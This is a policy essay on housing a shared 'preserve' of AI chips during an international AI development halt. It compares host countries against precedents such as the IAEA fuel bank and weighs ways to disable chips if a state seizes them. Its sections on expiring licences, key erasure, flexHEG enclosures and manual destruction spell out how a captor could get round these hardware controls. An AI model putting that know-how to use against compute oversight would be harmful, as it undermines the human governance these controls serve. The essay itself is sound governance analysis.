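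The closest precedent for a host agreement protects a warehouse in north-eastern Kazakhstan where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stores low-enriched uranium, the raw material for ordinary reactor fuel. A country can buy from this reserve if political disputes cut it off from its normal suppliers. According to the Arms Control Association, the reserve can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one large reactor.

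The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and the agency asked for hosts the following year. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Who Will Host the Fuel Bank?* (2011), a host needed an industrial plant that could handle the material and had to have joined the relevant treaties. Dalton's *IAEA and Kazakhstan in discussions on LEU bank* (2013) reported that Kazakhstan was still the only country to have formally expressed interest two years later. By then the agency had sent twelve technical missions. World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement* recalls reports from 2013 that earthquake risk and local opposition had ruled out the proposed site, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, but the bank was eventually built there. The two sides signed in August 2015, the agreement took effect in January 2017, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019, nearly nine years after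 the board's decision. The founders of a compute preserve should probably expect few volunteers and a similar wait.

The agreement is available in French as the IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017). Its main protections would all be useful to a preserve:

- **Ownership:** The uranium belongs to the IAEA, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it, even by passing a new law.
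- **Inviolable premises:** Outsiders may enter only with the consent of the IAEA's Director General, apart from certain exceptions.
- **Free passage:** Kazakhstan may not obstruct the movement of the agency's property and must process it quickly.
- **Customs exemption:** The agency pays no duties, and Kazakhstan's import and export bans do not apply to it.

Kazakhstan also covers the costs of storage, including electricity, heating and its own staff. The IAEA pays one euro a year.

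Some of the exceptions would be dangerous for a preserve. Kazakh officials may enter without consent for safety inspections or to deal with an emergency or the threat of one. The plant's operator must log each visit and report it to the IAEA, but only afterwards. A host could falsely report a fire to get in and seize the chips, so a preserve's agreement should require monitors from both rival powers to accompany every emergency crew.

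Free passage is also slow. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan 90 days' notice of anything it plans to import or export, and 30 days' notice of the route. Those periods are reasonable for uranium in steel cylinders, but under the same terms, members of a preserve who saw a coup coming could not lawfully fly the chips out in time.

The later articles in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) protect people. Kazakhstan must issue visas quickly and without charge, and may not expel the agency's staff for doing their official work. Staff are immune from arrest and can send coded messages and sealed bags that nobody may open. A preserve's host would have to give the same rights to monitors from every member state. If it delayed visas for Chinese monitors but not for American ones, the Americans could soon be monitoring the chips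 alone.

Kazakhstan provides the police and guards around the warehouse. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and equipment to protect against theft, sabotage or forcible seizure. This works well against thieves, but the agency has no force of its own to stop the guards from seizing what is stored there.

If the two sides disagree, three arbitrators decide. Kazakhstan and the Director General each choose one, and those two choose a third as chairman. Once one side has named its arbitrator, the other has six months to name its own, and the two arbitrators then have six months to agree on the chairman. If they fail, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses one. Forming the tribunal could therefore take a year, whereas a captor with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft agreement's limit on training in about three days. A host agreement can make a seizure plainly illegal, which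 makes it easier for other states to respond, but it cannot stop one.

The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically unless either side objects at least a year before the term ends. If one side seriously breaches it, the other can terminate with a year's notice, and the side at fault pays to move the bank. A preserve would need a similar clause that also allows the monitors to destroy the chips before leaving.

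### Why the fuel bank was an easier case

Kazakhstan has never seized the fuel bank's uranium, but it has had little reason to. It is the world's largest uranium producer, as the IAEA's Director General noted at the signing. The bank's uranium is enriched to at most 4.95%, far below weapons grade, and Kazakhstan has no plant to enrich it further. A host country would have much more reason to seize AI chips, because they are ready to use.

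The fuel bank is better evidence that rivals will accept a shared store in a country close to one of them. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, and the agency signed a transport agreement with Russia so that uranium could reach the site. Negotiators seem to value Kazakhstan's experience. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* reports that the country has come up as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium, which is far more sensitive than the material in the fuel bank.

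SESAME, a laboratory near Amman in Jordan, is a better test of the fourth requirement. Its synchrotron produces intense X-rays for studying proteins, materials and ancient objects. Its members include Israel, Iran, Pakistan, Turkey, Egypt, Cyprus and the Palestinian Authority, several of which do not recognise one another. They chose Jordan in 2000 partly because it had diplomatic relations with all the founding members and would let in their scientists. The laboratory opened in 2017, and Israelis and Iranians have sat together on its council.

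Politics still affected SESAME. Two Iranian physicists who had worked with it were assassinated in separate attacks in Tehran in 2010, and American sanctions made it hard for Iran to pay its contributions. High electricity prices also threatened the laboratory until it opened its own solar plant in 2019. SESAME shows that a small country can host scientists from enemy states for years, but it is weak evidence about the risk of seizure because a synchrotron is of no use to an army.

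Estonia and Luxembourg have set a smaller precedent that covers computers. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the servers much the same immunity as an embassy. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a framework for more of these "digital embassies". Luxembourg, like Jordan, has little to gain from breaking its promise. The data is encrypted, and similar servers are for sale everywhere. The preserve's host would have more to gain, because nobody would be selling chips like the preserve's during a halt.

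### How governments have treated foreign property under pressure

Russia is the clearest example of a host keeping valuable foreign machines. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing several hundred aircraft from foreign companies. Western sanctions required those companies to end the leases by 28 March, but on 14 March Russia passed a law that let its airlines re-register the aircraft at home and keep flying them. About 400 aircraft, worth some $10 billion, stayed in the country, even though Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty that protects owners' right to repossess aircraft. In 2025 a London court found that insurers had to cover much of the loss, so some owners were compensated for aircraft they did not get back.

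Russia was a great power at war, and its economy depended on those aircraft. A small host with a few thousand research chips would be under much less pressure. Even so, the law came only eighteen days after the invasion began, and a government with a good record could change just as quickly after a coup or the start of a war.

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia shows that a stable democracy may also take control of foreign property. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers need in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under a 1952 emergency law, which had never been used before, to gain the power to block the company's decisions. The minister feared that technology and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court also suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from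 Nexperia's plant in Guangdong, carmakers ran short of chips, and the minister suspended the order in November.

The Nexperia case is less alarming for a preserve because Nexperia was an ordinary company under Dutch law, with no treaty immunity, and the government did not take its machines. But officials who believed they were acting responsibly found an old law that gave them the power they wanted. A host agreement should therefore exempt the preserve from named emergency laws, as well as from confiscation in general.

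A host that keeps its word may still fail to protect the site. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iran's state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain centre because it supported American military and intelligence work. A preserve that banned military work would give attackers less of a pretext, though they might not believe the ban. Underground halls and air defences help, but Brookings warns that they are expensive and may not stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

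### Pressure from the United States

Governments can also lose their neutrality without a war, if a great power demands that they choose a side. In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), the letter's message was that countries cannot belong both to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, and to China's rival AI framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send the letter or whether the wording would change first.

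Kazakhstan, which had prompted the letter, joined Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework. It is the only country known to have joined both. Those memberships would count in its favor as host of a preserve, but the State Department saw them as a problem. An agreement between the United States and China would presumably end such pressure on the host, but it could return if relations soured.

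American export rules would be an obstacle even to a willing host. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that now requires suppliers to get a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, if the centre's computing power exceeds 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A preserve of 10,000 H100s would be about thirteen times the limit, and could admit a Chinese drug company only with American permission.

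The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The Commerce Department issued the rule without prior notice or public comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A founding treaty could override the rule, but the speed of the change is a reason to buy spare chips before the preserve opens.

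### Seven candidates compared

The ratings below are illustrative judgements, and others could reasonably change several of them. The United Arab Emirates stands in for the Gulf states. The 100,000 chips would need 140 MW, which the last column gives as an approximate share of each country's electricity use.

| Host | Little to gain | Hard to use | Able to protect | Open to both rivals | Share of electricity |
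|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | 2% |
| Norway | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | 1% |
| Iceland | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | 6% |
| Singapore | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | 2% |
| Kazakhstan | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | 1% |
| Mongolia | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | 12% |
| United Arab Emirates | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | 1% |

Switzerland already runs a machine of about the right size. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they released in 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft agreement's upper limit. Switzerland is therefore among the hosts best able to run the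 preserve or to misuse it.

Switzerland has friendly neighbours, a conscript army and long experience of hosting international organisations, but the American government did not fully trust it with chips. In January 2025, Swissinfo reported, a new US rule exempted eighteen countries and territories, including Norway, from limits on chip imports but left Switzerland out. Swiss ministers said they did not understand why. The United States never enforced the rule and has since scrapped it.

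Norway has plenty of hydropower. Its membership in NATO, the American-led military alliance, protects it from Russia, with which it shares a border, but makes it harder for China to accept as a host. Norway's Arctic islands of Svalbard have a more suitable legal status, because a 1920 treaty gives citizens of all its parties equal rights to live and do business there and bans the islands' use for war. China has had a research station there since 2004. But the main town runs on diesel generators and uses less electricity than 10,000 chips would.

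Iceland also belongs to NATO but has no army. With fewer than 400,000 people, it would struggle to staff a secret AI project. It has abundant hydropower and geothermal energy, but it also has active volcanoes.

Singapore has a capable military for its size and good relations with both rivals. It hosted the 2018 summit between President Trump and Kim Jong Un. But it is a small, crowded island with many AI engineers, and the US government now treats it as a smuggling risk.

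Kazakhstan's experience with the fuel bank counts in its favour, but its position between Russia and China is a drawback. During unrest in January 2022, its president invited in Russian-led troops, who left within a few weeks. If Kazakhstan had been hosting a preserve then, the preserve's members would have had to decide whether those troops were protecting it or capturing it.

Everything that enters Mongolia has to cross the territory or airspace of Russia or China, which weakens the country's case for becoming a neutral AI hub. Inside Mongolia describes that case as resting on renewable energy, a cool climate and a foreign policy that seeks "third neighbours" beyond those two. In September 2024, Mongolia received President Putin despite its duty, as a member of the International Criminal Court, to arrest him. Its government pointed out that the country depended on its neighbours for most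 of its fuel and over a fifth of its electricity. The same dependence might lead it to break a host agreement.

The United Arab Emirates can build quickly, but it wants to be an AI power. A state institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, a 2023 language model that also exceeds the draft agreement's upper limit. The strikes of March 2026 showed how vulnerable the region is to attack.

If Good counts as two points, Fair as one and Poor as zero, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Mongolia tie with five points each. Doubling the weight of protection puts Switzerland and Norway ahead with seven points, while doubling the weight of the first two columns puts Iceland and Mongolia ahead with nine. The choice therefore depends largely on whether the members fear the host more than they fear its neighbours. The host's ability to delay an attacker matters a great deal if the monitors need hours to disable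 the chips, but if they need only minutes, the members can choose a weaker and less tempted host.

### Plan A's sites in Mongolia and Canada

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes nearly the opposite approach to location. It would put new data centres where a rival could easily reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if the deal collapsed, China could annex the American sites and the United States the Chinese ones. The staff would presumably destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. Either way, each country would lose its new computing power without anyone firing missiles at northern Virginia, where many American data centres stand close to the capital.

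The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, doubted that Canadians would accept this. Kokotajlo replied that the planners were not committed to Canada and that many countries would welcome the influence. Mongolia, for example, might otherwise have no part in the AI economy. In return for hosting, it could get money, the right to see what the data centres were doing, and perhaps part ownership of them.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats these countries as convenient pieces of land, when their governments have interests of their own. Friedman also argues that exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. A government that expected to lose its chips might use them quickly, strike first, or destroy the other side's chips after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because some of a country's missiles would survive an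 attack and could be used to retaliate. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, the length of one term of the fuel bank's agreement.

Kokotajlo responds to the risk of hasty destruction by arguing that whoever started it would suffer badly, since the other side would respond in kind. Governments would therefore keep it for emergencies and settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. This argument may hold in a trade dispute, but it is less convincing once one side believes that the other is weeks away from superintelligence.

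For a preserve, the weakest part of the plan is its assumption that the staff in Mongolia would disable the chips in time. If they hesitated, China would capture working chips. Plan A can tolerate some losses, because both countries would still have their older data centres at home. A preserve would hold nearly all the chips that an agreement left in use, so it should be somewhere that neither rival's army can reach quickly.

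### One site or several

A single site is the cheapest to monitor and needs only one host agreement, but anyone who seized it would have every chip. If 10,000 chips were divided equally among four countries, someone who seized one site would have 2,500, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would take them about sixteen years instead of four.

However, more sites mean more chances of a seizure. If each site has a 1% chance of being seized every year, independently of the others, a single site has an 18% chance of being seized over twenty years. With four sites, the chance of losing at least one rises to 55%, but the chance of losing all of them is only about one in a thousand. The expected number of seized chips is the same in both cases, but using four sites makes a disaster less likely and a manageable loss more likely. The real advantage is smaller than in this calculation, because even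 a manageable loss could destroy confidence in the agreement, and a war that threatened one site might well threaten another.

Splitting the preserve across four sites would do little harm to science, since the larger Evo 2 model would take about 26 days on 2,500 chips and few projects need more. Ten monitoring posts at each site would raise the yearly monitoring cost from $7.5 million to $30 million. Finding hosts would be harder than paying for them, since the fuel bank attracted only one formal volunteer and its agreement took four years to negotiate.

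| Arrangement, with 10,000 chips | Chips exposed to one captor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 10,000 | Simplest to monitor | One failure exposes everything |
| Four sites in four countries | 2,500 | Limits each loss | Four hosts to find and trust |
| Two sites, each within reach of a rival | 5,000 | Each side can destroy half | Each side can also try to capture half |

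Two sites in different regions look like a sensible compromise, provided no single power could easily reach both. Switzerland and Singapore would be one such pair, and Iceland and Kazakhstan another. Washington and Beijing would each have some reason to distrust one of the hosts in the second pair, but those suspicions would roughly balance. Such a pair may be easier to agree on than one country that both governments consider neutral. Having two sites would also let the members close one if its host's politics changed, and keep using half the chips while they looked for a replacement.

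## Ways to disable chips permanently

In any host country, the preserve's monitors need a way to stop anyone who seizes the chips from using them. A shutdown may delay that use, but only incapacitation prevents it permanently.

The methods differ in how fast they work, what share of the chips survives, whether a state laboratory could undo the damage, and how much harm an accident would do. Accidents matter more here than in an ordinary data centre because nobody would be selling replacement chips during a halt. Few of these methods have public test results, so the ratings in the table are judgements.

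| Method | Time for 10,000 chips | Surviving share | Repair by a state laboratory | Cost of an accident | Suits existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power or network links | Seconds | 100% | None needed | Lost time | Yes |
| Letting licences expire | Minutes to days | 100%, but locked | Hard, less so if the lock is only software | Lost time | Partly |
| Erasing keys | Seconds | 100%, but locked | Possible with a copy of the missing software | Lost data | Partly |
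| Blowing built-in fuses | Seconds | Probably low | Very hard | Lost chips | No |
| Electrical damage | Seconds | Unknown | Very hard if the damage reaches the processor | Lost chips | Yes, with an added device |
| Crushing or shredding | Over eight hours for ten teams | Near zero if they finish | Practically impossible | Lost chips, a few at a time | Yes |

### Cutting power and network links

Cutting the power is the simplest method and the easiest to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that inspectors could confirm from outside that a data centre is off by measuring its power draw, accounting for its backup generators and perhaps using thermal cameras. A preserve can also easily follow the paper's advice to keep AI chips out of buildings that house other important computers, which an emergency shutdown would stop too.

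A power cut also empties the chips' working memory, so a captor would lose any work done since the last checkpoint. But the chips would be unharmed, and a state that could seize the building could probably find 14 MW of generators. Cutting the network links achieves even less, because a captor inside the building can reconnect them. Monitors could smash the network switches, which are far fewer than the servers, but the captor could take replacements from ordinary data centres, which use similar ones.

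The best-known case of remote disablement involves chipmaking machines. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML has not published how the method works, so outsiders can't tell whether it would shut the machines down temporarily or disable them permanently. The difference may matter less for these machines than for chips, because the machines need regular servicing and updates from ASML, while an H100 can run for years without help from Nvidia.

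### Licences that expire

Like the codes in Plan A, an expiring licence stops the chips unless somebody keeps renewing it. This is useful because, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

The quickest form of licensing changes only the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's components. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips could support such licences within a year if they had three fairly common security features. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. The licences would be vulnerable to physical attacks, though Petrie thought these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles would offer less protection against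 a government that had seized the building and had years to work on the chips than against smugglers.

The 2025 design puts the lock into the circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would control some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. The process has four steps:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it out of the chip.
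2. The authority that issues licences signs that number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when nothing is left.

Each licence is valid for only one random number, so nobody can reuse an old one. The blocks work independently, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, which means ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

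Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop legitimate work. That would be too long for a preserve, because 10,000 chips could pass the draft agreement's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Shorter licences would be practical if the issuer were in the same building, where a connection is easier to maintain. If each licence covered one hour's work, a captor would get about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP before the chips stopped. A chip also loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so monitors could cancel every licence at once by cutting the electricity.

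This shutdown would become permanent if the monitors destroyed every copy of the secret signing key. Petrie lists the loss of all the keys as a threat and recommends backups in several places. But a preserve might want to be able to destroy the keys on purpose, and every backup would make that harder.

The main obstacle is that the chips don't exist, as Petrie's design is for future ones. The design is also meant mainly to withstand a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that openly holds the chips and tries to unlock them only as a more ambitious case, but that case matters most for a preserve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include expiring licences in a proposed global "Compute Pause Button", but concede that not all its mechanisms are ready, particularly those that need hardware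 changes.

### Erasing a secret key

For decades, banks have used devices that erase their own secrets. These hardware security modules are small sealed computers that store the keys protecting customers' PINs. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, traces the idea back to naval codebooks weighted to sink and to mechanical cipher machines that lost their settings when someone opened the case. Early bank modules erased their keys when anyone lifted the lid, so maintenance crews wiped the keys every time they changed the batteries, and the bank's staff had to load them again.

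Later modules added a membrane of fine conducting lines, and cutting through it erases the keys. Anderson and his students spent years attacking IBM's 4758, a leading module of the early 2000s, and found flaws in the banking software but no way through the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices on sale with the US government's highest rating for such protection, and knew of no publicly known break of any of them. They still think a national intelligence service could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at an unknown cost per device.

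Key erasure is an excellent way for a preserve to destroy models. If the preserve stores all its weights in encrypted form, the monitors only have to erase a 32-byte key to make the weights unreadable. Overwriting 800 terabytes of checkpoints instead, at 10 gigabytes a second, would take about 22 hours. Key erasure fails if there is another copy of the key or the weights, but it helps answer the question of whether a preserve could safely keep a strong general-purpose model.

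Erasing a key works much less well on the chips, because it changes a few stored bits and leaves billions of working transistors intact. To stop a chip from running, designers have to encrypt something it needs at start-up, such as its firmware or its calibration settings. But the manufacturer also has the firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker might need to obtain it only once to unlock every captured chip, and that one disloyal employee could leak it. Calibration settings are harder to steal because each chip has its own, but a capable laboratory could probably measure them again.

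The protection also needs its own power source. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that safeguards can lapse when the electricity goes off, and suggests batteries or capacitors as a backup. Without a backup, monitors who cut the power first could prevent the stronger methods from working.

False alarms are common enough in this technology to be a serious problem. Anderson describes a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, and says temperature causes the most trouble. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, and Anderson's group bought security modules online that no longer worked when they arrived. A bank can buy another module for a few thousand dollars, but a preserve might have no way to replace a server.

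### Fuses, electrical damage and heat

Permanently disabling a chip requires changing its silicon. One way is to use antifuses, tiny links inside the chip that start open and close for good under a high voltage. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only when a particular pattern of them is closed. Closing the wrong ones would ruin the chip. To repair it, a laboratory would have to reverse microscopic changes at a great many points, then do the same for thousands of other chips. Designers would have to include the antifuses in the chip's original design, so this method cannot disable existing chips.

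An added device could damage existing chips by storing electrical energy and releasing it as excess voltage. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting because it doesn't require changing the main chip. The device would have to damage the processor itself, because if it destroyed only the surrounding power circuits, a repair shop could move the processor to a new board.

A third option is to burn through critical parts of a chip with reactive materials, an approach that Petrie and Aarne mention but call experimental. Some military equipment already contains small sealed charges that destroy its memory chips. According to *Tamper Resistance*, such equipment must simultaneously meet several requirements, including safe shipping, low weight and tolerance of extreme temperatures. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025)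 describes eight tests on an older Nvidia chip, some of which destroyed the chip completely while others left it intact.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded electronics that destroy themselves. Its Vanishing Programmable Resources programme, which began in 2013, aimed to keep lost battlefield sensors out of enemy hands. In 2015 the research company PARC demonstrated a small chip on specially stressed glass that shattered within seconds of a command. The demonstration proves that the idea works, but only for small devices. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and sits under a heavy cooling system, and nobody has shown that such a chip can be built on material meant to break.

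Engineers could measure the share of chips that still work after any of these methods by trying it on enough chips. By the same arithmetic as for spot inspections, 59 tests without a survivor would be fairly good evidence that the share is below 5%, and 300 that it is below 1%. At $30,000 a chip, the larger test would cost $9 million, but engineers could use some of the huge number of chips that would be scrapped under the agreement anyway.

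Such tests would not reveal every risk, because chips in a preserve could all survive for the same reason. The trigger might be faulty, for example, or a captor might cut a cable. If q is the chance that the whole system fails to fire and f is the share of chips that survive when it does fire, then

expected surviving share = q + (1 − q) × f

With q at 5% and f at 1%, the expected surviving share is about 6%. Most of that comes from the one case in twenty where every chip survives, so damaging each chip more thoroughly would hardly help. A second method with a 10% chance of failing would cut the chance of complete failure from 5% to 0.5%, but only if the two methods were independent, which would require separate triggers and separate stores of energy.

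Extra triggers also mean more accidents. If one chip in a thousand destroyed itself by mistake each year, the preserve would lose ten chips, worth $300,000, a small loss compared with its ordinary hardware faults. But a false command to the whole building would destroy $300 million of chips that nobody could replace.

### Crushing and shredding by hand

Physical destruction is the most certain method and works on any chip, but it is slow. At eight chips per server, ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers. A team that takes four minutes per server would need about 83 hours to destroy them all, and ten teams working in parallel would need more than eight hours.

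Four minutes per server is optimistic, because a server of this kind weighs about 130 kilograms and the team has to switch it off, open it, get past the cooling equipment and destroy eight separate processors. Smashing the case or the connectors would be faster, but the processors might survive.

More teams would speed up the work, but finishing in one hour would take 84 of them. Keeping even ten two-person teams on duty day and night would take 100 staff and cost $15 million a year, twice as much as the ten monitoring posts. Splitting the chips among four sites would cut the time to about two hours, but each site would need its own ten teams.

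The table gives the surviving share if soldiers stop ten teams before they finish.

| Time before interruption | Servers destroyed | Chips left working | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 150 | 8,800 | 88% |
| 4 hours | 600 | 5,200 | 52% |
| 8 hours | 1,200 | 400 | 4% |

In an hour, teams destroying chips manually would add only about 200 days to the roughly four years that a captor with 10,000 chips would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Built-in methods act on every chip at once, so they would take seconds whether the preserve held 1,000 chips or 100,000. Manual destruction is still worth preparing as a backup. If an automatic system had already disabled 95% of the chips, and the rest were in no more than 500 known servers, ten teams could destroy them in a little over three hours.

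### The USS Pueblo and the EP-3

There are two well-documented cases of American crews trying to destroy secret equipment before an adversary captured it. In January 1968, North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, a Navy intelligence ship. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) reports findings from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, which kept its assessments secret for many years. The seizure compromised up to 80% of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment on board. The crew destroyed only 5% of the electronic gear beyond repair or use. If monitors at a preserve with 10,000 chips did no better, a captor would get 9,500 usable or repairable chips.

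The NSA's experts called the destruction effort "highly disorganized" and faulted the officer in charge of the intelligence team for not drilling his men. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, describes the ship's equipment for destroying secret material as inadequate. According to an NSA damage report, the ship was also carrying four key generators, a type of encryption machine, for which it had no operational need. A preserve could make the same mistake by keeping a large stock of spare chips.

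Designers who plan to disable chips by erasing a key would be assuming that no other copy exists. The NSA made a similar assumption about captured cipher machines. It took some comfort from believing that the Soviet Union couldn't use them without the right keys, but it didn't know that John Walker, an American sailor, was selling those keys to Moscow.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew started destroying equipment as soon as the pilot decided to land there, but China still gathered a large amount of material, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. The official damage assessment, reproduced in The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, lists sensitive interception equipment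 and large volumes of technical data among the losses. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the damage as substantial but not catastrophic.

CBS News reported that investigators found no fault with the EP-3 crew's performance but recommended that such crews practise emergency destruction in their regular training. The crew had just survived a fall from about 22,000 feet and was probably still in shock.

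These cases probably exaggerate how badly on-site monitors would do, since monitors could have better tools and regular drills. But neither crew had anything like 1,250 heavy servers to destroy. Incomplete destruction would also matter less at a preserve, because a few hundred surviving AI chips add only a little to a captor's computing power, while one intact cipher machine can reveal how all the others work.

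### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, combines several of these methods. Its supporters described it in *flex HEGs memo* (2024) and at greater length in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024). Petrie and Aarne's study is part of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

A flexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor checks what the AI chip does against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip to protect them from tampering. The rules could cover the size of a training run, which chips may work together, or when a licence expires. Governments could change the rules later, but only if enough of the parties approved.

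The enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responding. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough while they are still in the building. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect an attempt to open it and can trigger permanent damage to the chip. If someone seized a preserve with tamper-responding enclosures, the chips would stop working when their licences ran out, and trying to open the enclosures to reverse the shutdown would destroy the chips.

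Heat makes such enclosures hard to build. Traditional security modules produce little heat, but Petrie and Aarne note that some new AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the protective layer. Repairs are also difficult, because nobody should be able to open an enclosure and use it again. A preserve of 10,000 chips might have 900 faults a year, and if half of those required someone to open a server, staff would have to break into more than a third of the enclosures every year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips inside each enclosure so that it can keep working after a few failures. Larger enclosures are easier to develop, and one could even surround the whole data centre, but an attacker would then have to defeat only that one.

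The 2024 memo's goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, and Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they also estimated that chips with the feature built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the others in frontier AI development: one to four years for design work, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become obsolete. A preserve needs only one batch of chips, so it could skip the wait for older chips to become obsolete, but it would have to order that batch before an agreement closed the factories.

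The public record up to late 2026 shows parts of such a system but no complete one. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. According to a recruitment notice by jonathan h., TamperSec, a company that develops enclosures for AI hardware, sought engineers to work on prototypes. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. A preserve that opened in the next few years could not count on having such enforcement.

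### Disabling chips that already exist

The first preserve would therefore probably have to use ordinary chips such as H100s, which have no antifuses designed to ruin them and no security blocks spread through their circuits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that governments would have to manage stocks of such chips separately.

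For these chips, the monitors could combine a firmware licence, encrypted storage, a separate device on each server that can damage the processors, and tools for destroying them by hand. The firmware licence and the encryption would come first because a mistake with either does less harm. In a real seizure, the monitors would rely mainly on the damaging device. It would also need the most testing, since it is the only one of the four that could quickly put the processors beyond repair.

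Someone who seized the chips could remove an external device more easily than a circuit inside the chip. But the monitors would need the device to work only once, within minutes of an order, while they were still in the building. That is much easier than protecting a stolen chip for years in a foreign laboratory. Rival governments can also inspect external devices more easily. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. If someone had hidden a flaw in the chip itself, nobody could correct it after delivery.

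### The dispute over kill switches

Any proposal to put an off switch in AI chips now has to deal with a dispute between China and Nvidia. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a statement in which the regulator said that American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The statement offered no technical evidence.

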